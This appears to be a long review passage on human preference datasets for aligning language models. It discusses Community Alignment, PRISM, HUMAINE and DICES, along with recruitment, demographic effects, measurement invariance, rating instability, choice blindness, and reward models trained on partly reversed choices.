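### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta collected the dataset in two rounds, in April–May and September–October 2025. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries as the survey. In each comparison, a participant chose one of four replies. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, whereas PRISM is almost entirely in English.

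Each conversation lasted two to four turns. It opened with either one of 1,146 prepared prompts, which professionals translated into the other languages, or the participant's own message about something important to them. Participants wrote all later messages themselves. Llama 3.3 70B generated every reply. In the opening turn, three of the four replies were negatively correlated and the fourth was the default. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated.

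For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so the dataset can show how opinions differ on identical text, which PRISM rarely can.

But the prepared prompts avoid many of the subjects people disagree about most. Llama wrote them under instructions to leave out politics, human rights, and mental and physical health, among other subjects. Those instructions might have excluded the prompt about loss. Contested subjects appear mainly in participants' own messages, which rarely repeat, so the clearest measurements of disagreement concern safer subjects such as travel, writing and career advice.

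Participants explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. One praised a reply for "recognizing each child develops at their own pace". Each explanation refers to a particular choice, whereas PRISM's comments cover a whole conversation. Participants had to write in English so that auditors could check their reasons, which may have made non-native speakers' explanations less detailed.

The median participant completed 26 conversations, versus six in PRISM, and made 67 comparisons, so developers have more data for fitting a model to one person. The organisers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks. In one check, only one of four replies was relevant, and the others were absurd, such as a recipe in answer to a request for a science essay.

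### Do people choose by values when the replies differ?

People offered replies with different values may still choose between them for other reasons. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the reasons in PRISM participants' comments on values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factuality.

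The researchers also sorted the pairs of preferred and rejected replies into four equal groups by how much the two replies differed in values. From the most similar group to the most different, the share of comments that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%. People seem to mention values more when the replies differ somewhat, but the share does not keep rising as the difference grows. People may also be influenced by values without naming them. A religious participant might call a reply that mentions faith "helpful". The written reasons in Community Alignment could be a better test because its replies vary more and each reason concerns one choice.

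Replies can also differ in one respect and be alike in another. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how far replies endorsed what the user had said. In Community Alignment, the preferred and rejected replies tied on this measure in 70% of pairs, compared with 52% in Chatbot Arena and 40% in Anthropic's data. The preferred reply was more agreeable in 15.8% of Community Alignment pairs and less agreeable in 14.3%, a gap of 1.5 points, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in Anthropic's data.

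Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the gaps differ partly because the projects asked different people to make different kinds of judgement. Ties probably matter too, since the instruction asked for different values, not different degrees of agreement. But ties can't explain everything, because even without them the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in about 52% of Community Alignment pairs and 59% of pairs in the other two datasets.

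Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. If independent replies fail to reveal two of the broadest known differences in values, the usual method has a serious gap. Negatively correlated replies do reveal those two differences, but they could still miss much of what people disagree about. The evidence that they reveal differences in other values comes mainly from examples, such as the replies about procrastination.

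Replies written to differ from one another may also be unlike anything a deployed model would say. One of Llama's replies about procrastination began "As someone who values productivity", which sounds more like a character than an assistant. For Community Alignment, the researchers told the model to avoid such openings, but a participant may still reject a religious reply for being clumsy rather than for being religious.

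The source of the replies can also affect training. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to improve a multilingual model, EuroLLM-9B. Training on its own replies usually helped, but training on another model's replies improved results by at most 1.7 points and sometimes made them slightly worse. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the smaller Llama model learned values from the larger one's replies, though the two models are closely related and the test measured only the values expressed.

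A developer can reduce this risk by including an ordinary reply in every set, as Community Alignment does in the opening turn. Participants can then show whether they prefer any of the alternatives to what the model would normally say. The dataset's later turns don't include an ordinary reply, so participants who would have preferred one can't choose it.

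## Who should give the feedback, and what do group differences show?

Showing people replies that reflect different values reveals disagreement only if those people have different preferences. A developer therefore also has to decide whom to ask, based on whose preferences the feedback should represent. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a country's average and the average of one age group within it are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

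They give an invented case in which two equally large groups choose between options A and B, with 80% of one group and 20% of the other preferring A. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points, yet it correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer A. Matching the average is therefore no evidence that a model fits any particular group. However, dividing people into ever smaller groups leaves fewer people in each group on whom to base estimates.

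### Four ways to recruit

| Method | Example | People it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selected visitors | Chatbot Arena | Anyone who doesn't seek out and compare chatbots |
| Crowdworkers, without quotas | Anthropic's 2022 data | People who don't do paid tasks online, and often older people |
| Quota samples | PRISM, HUMAINE | The same people, apart from the groups that have quotas |
| National panels | YouGov's survey for Community Alignment | People who don't join survey panels |

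Visitors to a public site cost little and can supply millions of votes. But Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena because its voters are anonymous and choose to take part. More votes reduce random error but don't make the voters more representative, and an analyst who doesn't know who voted can't correct for missing groups.

A project that hires crowdworkers (people who do paid tasks online) without quotas often ends up with a small and unusual group. Kirk and colleagues compared PRISM with early datasets that reported who took part. The 28 people who supplied most of Anthropic's feedback all lived in the United States, and none was over 54. Of the 40 people OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, 19 answered questions about their background. More of these 19 lived in the Philippines or Bangladesh than in the United States, and none was 65 or older.

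An organiser can use quotas to reserve places for particular groups. Quotas correct imbalances only in the characteristics they cover, and only if enough suitable people sign up. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for aligning models with values around the world, used Prolific to find people to judge its trained model. The researchers recruited participants in India, Brazil and Japan but could not find enough in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

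A national panel is a pool of people who have agreed to answer surveys. A polling company selects people from this pool to form a sample that resembles the population. The sample includes people who aren't looking for online work, but only those willing to join a panel.

### PRISM's recruitment plan

Kirk and colleagues wanted detailed samples of the United Kingdom and the United States, and some coverage of every world region. For each of the two countries, they ordered a sample of 300 people, the minimum for Prolific to match a sample to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. After the cyberattacks on the site, some participants returned to find that Prolific had given their places to others. The researchers kept and paid both groups, so the samples grew to 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom.

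For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues had to work around an uneven supply of participants. About 100,000 people on Prolific spoke fluent English and lived in the country where they were born, and some 70% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 in Africa were in South Africa, and Asia had only 32, not counting Israel. If they had opened the study to everyone at once, people from a few countries would have filled most of the places.

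They therefore split recruitment into 33 studies, with one each for the United Kingdom, the United States and Asia, and one for each of 30 other countries. They set the number of places to give the regions similar shares, capped each country outside the two main samples at 100, and balanced men and women where a country had enough of both.

The plan widened participation but could only recruit people who were already on Prolific. Participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, and 48% lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. About 65% were White, 59% had a university degree and 59% were native English speakers. Of the 88 participants living in Africa, 86 were in South Africa. No participants lived in India or China. The dataset includes 31 Muslims and five Hindus, too few to describe what either group wants from a model.

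Kirk and colleagues required participants to live in the country where they were born so that expatriates would not stand in for local people, but this also discouraged immigrants from taking part. About 12% of participants turned out to have moved country anyway, and the researchers kept them in the study.

Anyone who reuses the data can reduce its Western skew by removing the British and American samples, but the remaining participants also had to be fluent in English. In many countries, fluent English speakers who work online probably differ from the rest of the population in education, income and experience with technology.

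### How well the samples matched the census

Prolific matched each characteristic separately, so a sample can have the right share of women and of people over 65 but too few women over 65. When a group's places fill too slowly, which is common for older people, Prolific also gives the unfilled places to other groups.

Kirk and colleagues compared the combinations of age, ethnicity and gender in their British and American samples with recent census data. The British sample was fairly close, but the American one had too many White and middle-aged people and too few in the category that included Hispanic participants. The researchers then selected subsets that fit better, with 243 people from the United Kingdom and 230 from the United States. The remaining differences from the census were within about 7 percentage points, or 10 to 15 people.

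Small samples limit how closely researchers can match the characteristics they want. In one calculation, the target number of Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83. The researchers also had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. Discarding people to improve the match on three characteristics makes the sample less reliable on everything else, including politics, education and income, which Prolific had not matched.

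### What happens when a few people choose for everyone?

Unrepresentative feedback matters if it leads developers to choose a model that other people like less. Kirk and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on the participants' real scores:

1. Draw a deciding group at random from the American sample. Some groups had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people of all kinds. Others had 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
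2. Choose the model with the highest average score from that group in the opening turns.
3. Calculate the average score that a wider population gave the chosen model. The researchers did this for everyone, for people who were not men, for people who were not White and for people under 45.
4. Repeat the draw many times and compare the results.

They call the average in the third step the population's welfare. They also ran a version based on choices, where welfare is how often people picked the model's reply when it was among those offered.

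Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model with lower welfare because their average ratings vary more by chance. Suppose one model is better than another by 5 points on average, and the gap varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points. The worse model would look better about 30% of the time in a group of ten people, and about 5% of the time in a group of 100.

A larger group doesn't solve the problem if its members are too similar. When 100 American men chose the model, the results for the whole population were worse than when 100 people from the full sample chose it. For any minimum level of welfare, the mixed group's choice was at least as likely to reach it. Groups of similar people tended to choose models that served people outside the group less well.

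A group of 100 White people appeared to choose better for the American population as a whole than a mixed group of the same size, but its choices left non-White people worse off. Someone who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the White group and missed this loss.

The most popular model in the American sample won 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually against three others. Its share could only have been lower if participants had compared all 21 models. The figure doesn't measure how many people found the model acceptable. But any single choice of model leaves more than half of people without their favourite, and the rules for combining preferences determine which people those are.

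The results were similar in the British sample and in a version that estimated the scores participants would have given to models they never saw. Kirk and colleagues warn that the samples are small and that the groups differed in their conversation topics as well as their tastes. Men, for example, may have chosen a different model because they asked different questions. The deciding groups were also drawn from the same pool of people whose welfare the researchers measured, which favours large mixed groups because their average scores resemble the pool's. The simulation is good evidence against relying on ten people, but weaker evidence about how much any particular group loses.

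### Rankings by region and by age

PRISM's model rankings also varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places among people born in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven places among those born in Africa.

These shifts may be mostly noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people from the whole dataset, the rankings varied so much between groups that almost any of the top ten models could come first. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, 91 of them in South Africa. A shift of seven places in a group that small is a reason to collect more data, but it doesn't support a conclusion about a whole continent.

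HUMAINE has far more people for each comparison, but only from the United States and the United Kingdom. Its 22 groups are three age ranges and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the United States and five in the United Kingdom. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

One participant can be young, Asian and a Democrat, so comparing raw results for Democrats and Republicans would mix politics with age and ethnicity. Petrova and colleagues estimate the three effects together. For a comparison between models A and B, their formula is

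advantage of A = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustment for A − adjustment for B) / √3

Each model has one skill that is the same for all participants, plus an adjustment that varies between them. The adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep the total on the same scale as a single number. The method assumes that adjustments are small unless the data show otherwise, which stops a few odd votes from moving a model far. The researchers weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population to produce the overall ranking. If people over 55 are 20% of participants but 40% of adults, their adjustment gets a weight of 40%.

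Age made the largest difference to how models ranked. Across 28 models, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with older participants in both countries.

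Some of the 2.8-place shift must be due to chance, because many models in the lower part of the ranking were too close to separate. But chance also affects the political and ethnic rankings, which shifted only about half as much.

Older participants also declared more ties on the overall winner, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group. Ties on task performance rose with age from 32% to 39%, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. But participants chose their own topics, so older people may have asked questions that the models answered equally well.

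### Why demographics say little about individuals

In a later analysis of HUMAINE covering 51 models, Prolific concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. A ranking can still change with age, because a weak effect on each person can produce a clear difference between large groups.

Suppose that 55% of older participants prefer model A to model B, and 45% of younger ones do, with equal numbers in each group. The share of the variation in votes that age explains is

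0.05² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.01, or 1%

Here 0.05 is each group's distance from the overall average of 50%, and the denominator is the total variance of a vote that splits evenly. Someone who used age to guess each person's vote would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But with 2,000 votes from each group, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points, so the two groups clearly rank the models in opposite orders. In the middle of a crowded ranking, where neighbouring models are almost equal, a much smaller difference can move a model several places.

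Prolific found the same pattern between countries. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places lower.

The 1% figure comes from how much participants wrote in their optional comments, so it doesn't directly measure how well demographics predict votes. Prolific also compared the groups' styles of judging, such as whether all the attribute answers agreed with the overall choice, and found that each style's share varied by only about a percentage point from group to group. When Prolific tried to predict the votes themselves, information about the participant barely helped.

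Judging style was linked to much larger differences. For the pairs of models that participants compared most often, the winner's share varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles. But Prolific infers a participant's style from the same answers used to pick the winner, so a developer can't use it to decide whom to recruit. Prolific plans to test whether psychological questionnaires can predict people's style before they vote.

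Demographic quotas are therefore useful for making a sample resemble a population and for checking whether a model serves some groups badly. But demographics are a poor basis for guessing what a particular 60-year-old wants. Learning that requires the person's own feedback, as the PRISM-X results also suggest.

### Many people judging the same conversation

In PRISM and HUMAINE, people from different groups usually judged different conversations, so the effects of topic and taste are hard to separate. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided this problem by showing many people the same stored conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply over up to five turns. Participants judged whether the chatbot's last reply was safe, not which of several replies they preferred.

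The dataset has two parts. In the first, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of people in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They later removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 judgements of every conversation. In the second part, 173 people in India and the United States split the judging of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 judgements.

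Most projects collect three to five judgements per item, which is too few to distinguish a minority view from chance variation. If a third of people consider a conversation unsafe, the majority of three randomly chosen raters will call it unsafe about 26% of the time. With 104 raters, the majority will almost always call it safe, but the data will also show that about a third of them disagreed.

Aroyo and colleagues counted a person's verdict as "unsafe" if that person answered yes to any of the safety questions. About 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30% of the conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, and on 4% the reverse happened. The experts may have noticed harms that others missed, or they may have applied company rules that most people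 don't share. The comparison can't show which, but it shows that a few experts and a varied public are not interchangeable.

The dataset also shows that whether members of one group agree with each other more than members of another depends on how agreement is measured. Among ethnic groups, Latino participants agreed with one another most on a measure of agreement beyond chance, but White participants agreed most when the measure was the share of people who gave the most popular answer. The two measures can conflict because a group that calls nearly everything safe will have large majorities, even if its members never object to the same conversations.

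Groups of about 20 people are still small, and removing careless participants involves some guesswork. Aroyo and colleagues excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

### Does "helpful" mean the same thing to everyone?

Two groups with the same values may still score the same reply differently because they interpret the rating criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. All three might agree on how informative, supportive and practical a reply is and still give it different scores.

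It may make sense to give people different models if they want different things, but if they understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it. Asking the same person twice won't reveal a difference in understanding, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

Psychologists call the property that is missing here measurement invariance. *Lost in Translation* (2026) defines it simply: scores from two versions of a test are comparable only if both versions measure the same thing. The same applies to one test that two groups take. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend three ways to check:

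- **Differential item functioning:** compare people from two groups who have the same overall opinion of a reply. If they still answer one question differently, that question probably works differently in the two groups.
- **Factor analysis across groups:** test whether the questions relate to one another, and to the underlying opinion, in the same way in each group.
- **Interviews:** ask people what they took the question to mean.

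Factor analysis usually treats an answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = starting level + loading × underlying opinion + error

The loading shows how strongly the answer depends on the opinion. If loadings differ between groups, the question captures the opinion better in one group than in the other. If the starting levels differ, people with the same opinion give different scores, for example because one group avoids the top of a scale. Two groups' average scores can be compared only if their loadings and starting levels are equal.

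Prolific ran the factor analysis on HUMAINE's five questions. The loadings differed by less than 0.04 between the United Kingdom and the United States, between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 55 and over, and between ethnic groups. This suggests that the questions relate to one another in the same way across these groups. Prolific does not report a test of the starting levels, but that matters less than it would if participants had scored each model separately. They compared two models, so a person who is harsh on both still has to pick a winner or declare a tie.

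The result doesn't prove that everyone understood "trust" in the same way. The halo effect could produce matching loadings by itself if people in every group let one overall impression guide all their answers. People can also form that impression for different reasons. Interviews would be a better test of what the words meant to participants. The result covers only two countries that share a language.

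Comparisons across languages add further problems. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), which compares social media posts with international surveys, warns that country rankings can mix real differences with the effects of translation, answering habits, and norms about what people say in public. PRISM's slider scores can have the same problem. Ranking models by each person's own order of preference, as PRISM's regional rankings do, removes differences in how harshly people score, but it doesn't show whether they were judging the same quality.

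Recent work beyond English gives only partial answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the five countries in YouGov's survey looked alike because the prompts were everyday and non-political. In *PLURAL*, people chose the model trained for their country's values over the ordinary one 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, and only the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. Establishing that Brazilians responded differently from the others would require a direct test of the difference between countries.

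*Lost in Translation* proposes checking such gaps by measuring how large a difference the same procedure produces within one language. A developer could give two groups of French participants differently worded versions of one question and compare their scores. If the wording alone moves the average by 8 points, an 8-point gap between French and Hindi participants is not evidence that they want different things.

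## Does a recorded preference reflect a stable view?

Wording can shift one person's scores as well as a group's average. A participant who gives a reply 85 today might give it 40 a few days later. Most datasets hold only one judgement of each reply from each person, so developers can't detect such changes.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that collectors should check for such instability before deciding how to combine different people's feedback. They distinguish four possible explanations for a recorded answer, and they sort 44 cases from PRISM in which the same person gave very different scores to the same reply to the same message.

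| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example from PRISM, with the scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the participant answers because the interface asks | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
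| Measurement artefact | A misread reply, a confusing task or another fault in the measurement | A reply that only repeated the participant's message: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing that an insurrection's leader can't be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. The idea of a constructed preference comes from research on decisions. In a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down.

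Ghafouri and colleagues would have developers discard non-attitudes, fix the question or interface that produced an artefact, and train on genuine preferences. Constructed preferences fall in between. Someone who picks reply A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and the researchers accept that a model can learn from it.

### Repeated scores in PRISM

PRISM's organisers did not plan a retest, but some participants sent the same message more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had scored replies to near-identical messages. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the scores differed by 15 points or more.

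Only 65 of the 136 repeats had identical replies. In the other 71, the participant may simply have liked one reply better rather than changed their mind. The same model wrote both replies in 44 of the 65, and these are the cases in the table. Their scores differed by 35 points on average. But the researchers classified only repeats with large score differences, so we can't tell from these 44 cases how often people score the same reply inconsistently.

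The paper also reports that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is much higher than the overall rate. The two figures can differ because the overall rate counts each pair once, while the median counts each person once. For example, if one person has eight consistent pairs and two others have one inconsistent pair each, the overall inconsistency rate is 20%, but the median person's rate is 100%.

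Weighting is probably not the whole explanation. An appendix to the paper reports a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs, selected with the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median fits this pool much better than the 683 pairs. PRISM participants scored several replies to every message, which by itself produces tens of thousands of pairs with the same message and different replies. If the larger pool includes these, many of the pairs counted as inconsistent only show people preferring one reply to another, as the task asked them to. The 56.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that people contradict themselves more than half the time.

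The classification of the 44 cases also involves guesswork. The researchers called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no preference that would explain it, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages ended up in that group. Participants may have had reasons that the researchers missed. PRISM's opening turn shows up to four replies, so a participant might like a plain greeting more beside a failed reply than beside a livelier one.

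### Ratings of harm

To study subjects where values matter more, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by changing boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

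One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a participant could reasonably disagree. For example, "ignoring alarms" sounds reckless to anyone, but seeing the danger in the other version takes some technical knowledge.

The researchers then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

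A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out participants with high ratios flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five people, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Panels drawn from the more consistent half reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11.

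This ratio does not measure whether people change their minds, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons at 95 gets a lower ratio than someone who gives 20 to a question about the history of explosives and 100 to a request for a bomb recipe, though both may hold settled views. People who rate everything near the top of the scale also have little room to vary. The flipped verdicts show that the outcome depends on whose ratings a developer keeps, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model.

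### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a reply they rejected is presented as their choice. Fifty participants recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page displayed the selected reply with a question about why it was better. Four times per participant, the page instead displayed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

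Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 reported none of their four swaps. The result is similar to that of a 2005 experiment with photographs of faces, in which people failed to notice 87% of swaps when they happened.

The reasons participants wrote were more mixed. In 21% of the swaps, the participant praised something found only in the reply they had rejected. In 34.5%, the reason matched the reply they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In another 35.5%, the reason was too vague to match to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people who seemed not to notice the swap had therefore kept their original preference, and some may have assumed the wrong text was a technical fault. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

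The experiment shows that people often fail to notice or report a switched choice, which partly depends on memory. It doesn't show that they would have chosen differently if asked again. In ordinary collection nobody swaps the replies, so the recorded choice is still the one the person made. The result is more worrying for written explanations, since people can give a fluent reason for a choice they did not make. The participants were reading other people's conversations. People might remember replies to their own questions better, but Wu did not test this.

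### Training on reversed choices

The damage from wrong recorded choices depends on how many are wrong and which ones. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs after randomly reversing some of the choices, then tested the models on pairs with the original choices. The smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10% of the choices reversed. It lost 4.5 points with 30% reversed and 17.4 points with 50% reversed, when the choices contained no information.

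The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies shrank much sooner. It halved when about 16% of choices were reversed for the smaller model, and about 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry model helps explain why accuracy held up better. If people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share r of the records is reversed, A wins in the data with probability

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

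If reply A would win 90% of comparisons but 20% of preferences are reversed when recorded, A still wins 74% of the time. The reward model should still rank A first, but the score gap that fits the data falls from about 2.2 to 1.0. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change because it depends only on which reply ranks higher.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies and scored the picks with a model trained on the original choices. As the share of reversed choices rose, the picks beat a random selection by less, and at 50% they were no better than random. Even at 50%, the reward model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

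Reversals did far more harm when Wu concentrated them on close calls. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left much of it intact. Participants are probably least reliable on close calls, so reversing pairs at random may understate the problem. But Wu reversed every choice in the group, and a participant who was guessing would reverse only about half.

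### Asking the same person twice

A direct way to measure stability is to repeat the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants rejudged pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT questions after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

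With so few comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Not all of the other 32% are reversals, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

Setting ties aside, two different situations could produce 68% agreement, and a single retest cannot distinguish them. Everyone might pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or people might have fixed views on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case a developer should keep every choice as slightly noisy evidence, but in the second most choices carry no information about what people prefer.

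*DRACULA* (2026) found a similar level of stability in a different task. Its participants selected the actions they wanted an AI research agent to take, and 18 of them later repeated the selection for four of their own queries. The new selections matched the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-5, given each person's history, predicted the original selections almost as well, at 0.664. But it did poorly on some people with stable preferences, so its errors were not all due to people changing their minds.

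People's recorded preferences can be inconsistent even within one sitting. Kirk and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.57 between PRISM-X participants' rankings and their slider scores. If there were no ties, about 79% of pairs of conversations were in the same order on both measures. Participants had no time to change their minds, so the disagreement must come from differences between the formats, how carefully participants used them, or conversations that were nearly equal.

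### HUMAINE's 66% ceiling

If people's choices are partly unstable, no program can predict them perfectly. Prolific tried to predict which model a HUMAINE participant would choose from features of the two conversations, including length, structure, flattery and an AI's ratings of quality. The predictions were right about 66% of the time. Tuning the method changed this by no more than half a percentage point, and using a language model that read both conversations and the participant's past reasoning changed it by about one percentage point.

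Prolific does not conclude that the other 34% is noise, because it has not yet retested the same people on the same comparisons. Some choices may depend on things its measures missed, such as whether an answer suited the person's situation. HUMAINE also favours pairs of models whose winner is hard to predict, which keeps the ceiling lower than it would be for random pairs.

The share of correct guesses matches an earlier Prolific finding that one factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' five answers. Prolific says the match is "probably not a coincidence", but the two shares measure different things, and there is no general reason for them to be equal.

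The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* shows why repeated judgements would help. If its 68% agreement also held in HUMAINE, the best possible predictor would be right 68% of the time in the coin-toss case and 80% in the case where everyone has a usual favourite. Prolific's 66% would be close to the best possible in the first case but leave considerable room for improvement in the second.

### Inattention, trivial content and averaging

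Inconsistent ratings may simply mean that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently. In PluriHarms, traits such as age, education and politics did little to explain which people had a high inconsistency ratio, so collectors can't avoid the problem by screening on those traits. But attention checks catch only obvious carelessness, and someone can pass one and still skim the next reply. The researchers themselves attribute the score of 47 for a reply that just repeated the question to careless reading or confusion.

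A more serious objection to the PRISM evidence is that exact repeats come disproportionately from exchanges nobody has strong feelings about, because models tend to give identical replies to simple messages such as "Hello". Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings or similar formulas, 8 were factual, and only 4 concerned values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that instability matters most for judgements about values, but four cases are too few to support this. Their evidence on values comes mainly from the harm ratings, which are not preferences between replies.

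Others argue that individual errors cancel out in a large dataset. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in model replies, supports this. It repeatedly split the judgements into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. The reliability between halves was 0.975 when the replies labelled the advertising and 0.966 when they didn't, close to the maximum of 1. Wu's finding that a few random reversals hardly affect accuracy also fits this view.

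Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. In PluriHarms, 22% of people responded very differently to the two versions of a question about finding flaws in software, yet the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor prompts, 24% responded very differently, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding participants would not close the second gap if the wording pushed people in the same direction. Splitting the data in half would not reveal this effect either, because both halves would contain the same wording.

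A developer could add terms for noisy participants or ambiguous questions to the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can help but object that it treats an answer that reflects no view as a noisy measurement of a real view. Averaging also doesn't help a developer fit a model to one person unless that person has given many judgements.

### Written preferences after two years

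People's written descriptions of what they want look much more stable. At the end of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 participants the instructions each had written for an ideal AI about 22 months earlier, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Given the chance to revise it, 46.8% made some change, usually a small one. The researchers sorted the topics people mentioned into 20 groups, and only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%.

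This test was easier than the three-day retest because participants saw their old answer and only had to agree with it, whereas those in the retest had to choose again with their earlier answer hidden. In Wu's experiment, people often accepted a choice that was shown on screen as theirs even when it wasn't, which is a reason for caution here. General wishes are also easy to keep endorsing. Someone can want honest, polite answers for years and still be unsure which of two such answers is better. For a fairer comparison, participants could have written new instructions before seeing their old ones.

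Models trained on PRISM's 2023 feedback still beat the ordinary model in 2025, so the ratings captured some lasting preferences. Most of that advantage came from pooled feedback, so it is better evidence of lasting shared tastes than of stable individual ones.

### Checks that a collector can add

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each participant's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. To estimate an individual's consistency, they recommend at least 15–20 repeats per person. At a 5% rate, each person would have to judge 300–400 items, but the median Community Alignment participant made only 67 comparisons. Most live projects can therefore use repeats to estimate the reliability of the whole dataset, but not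 each participant's consistency.

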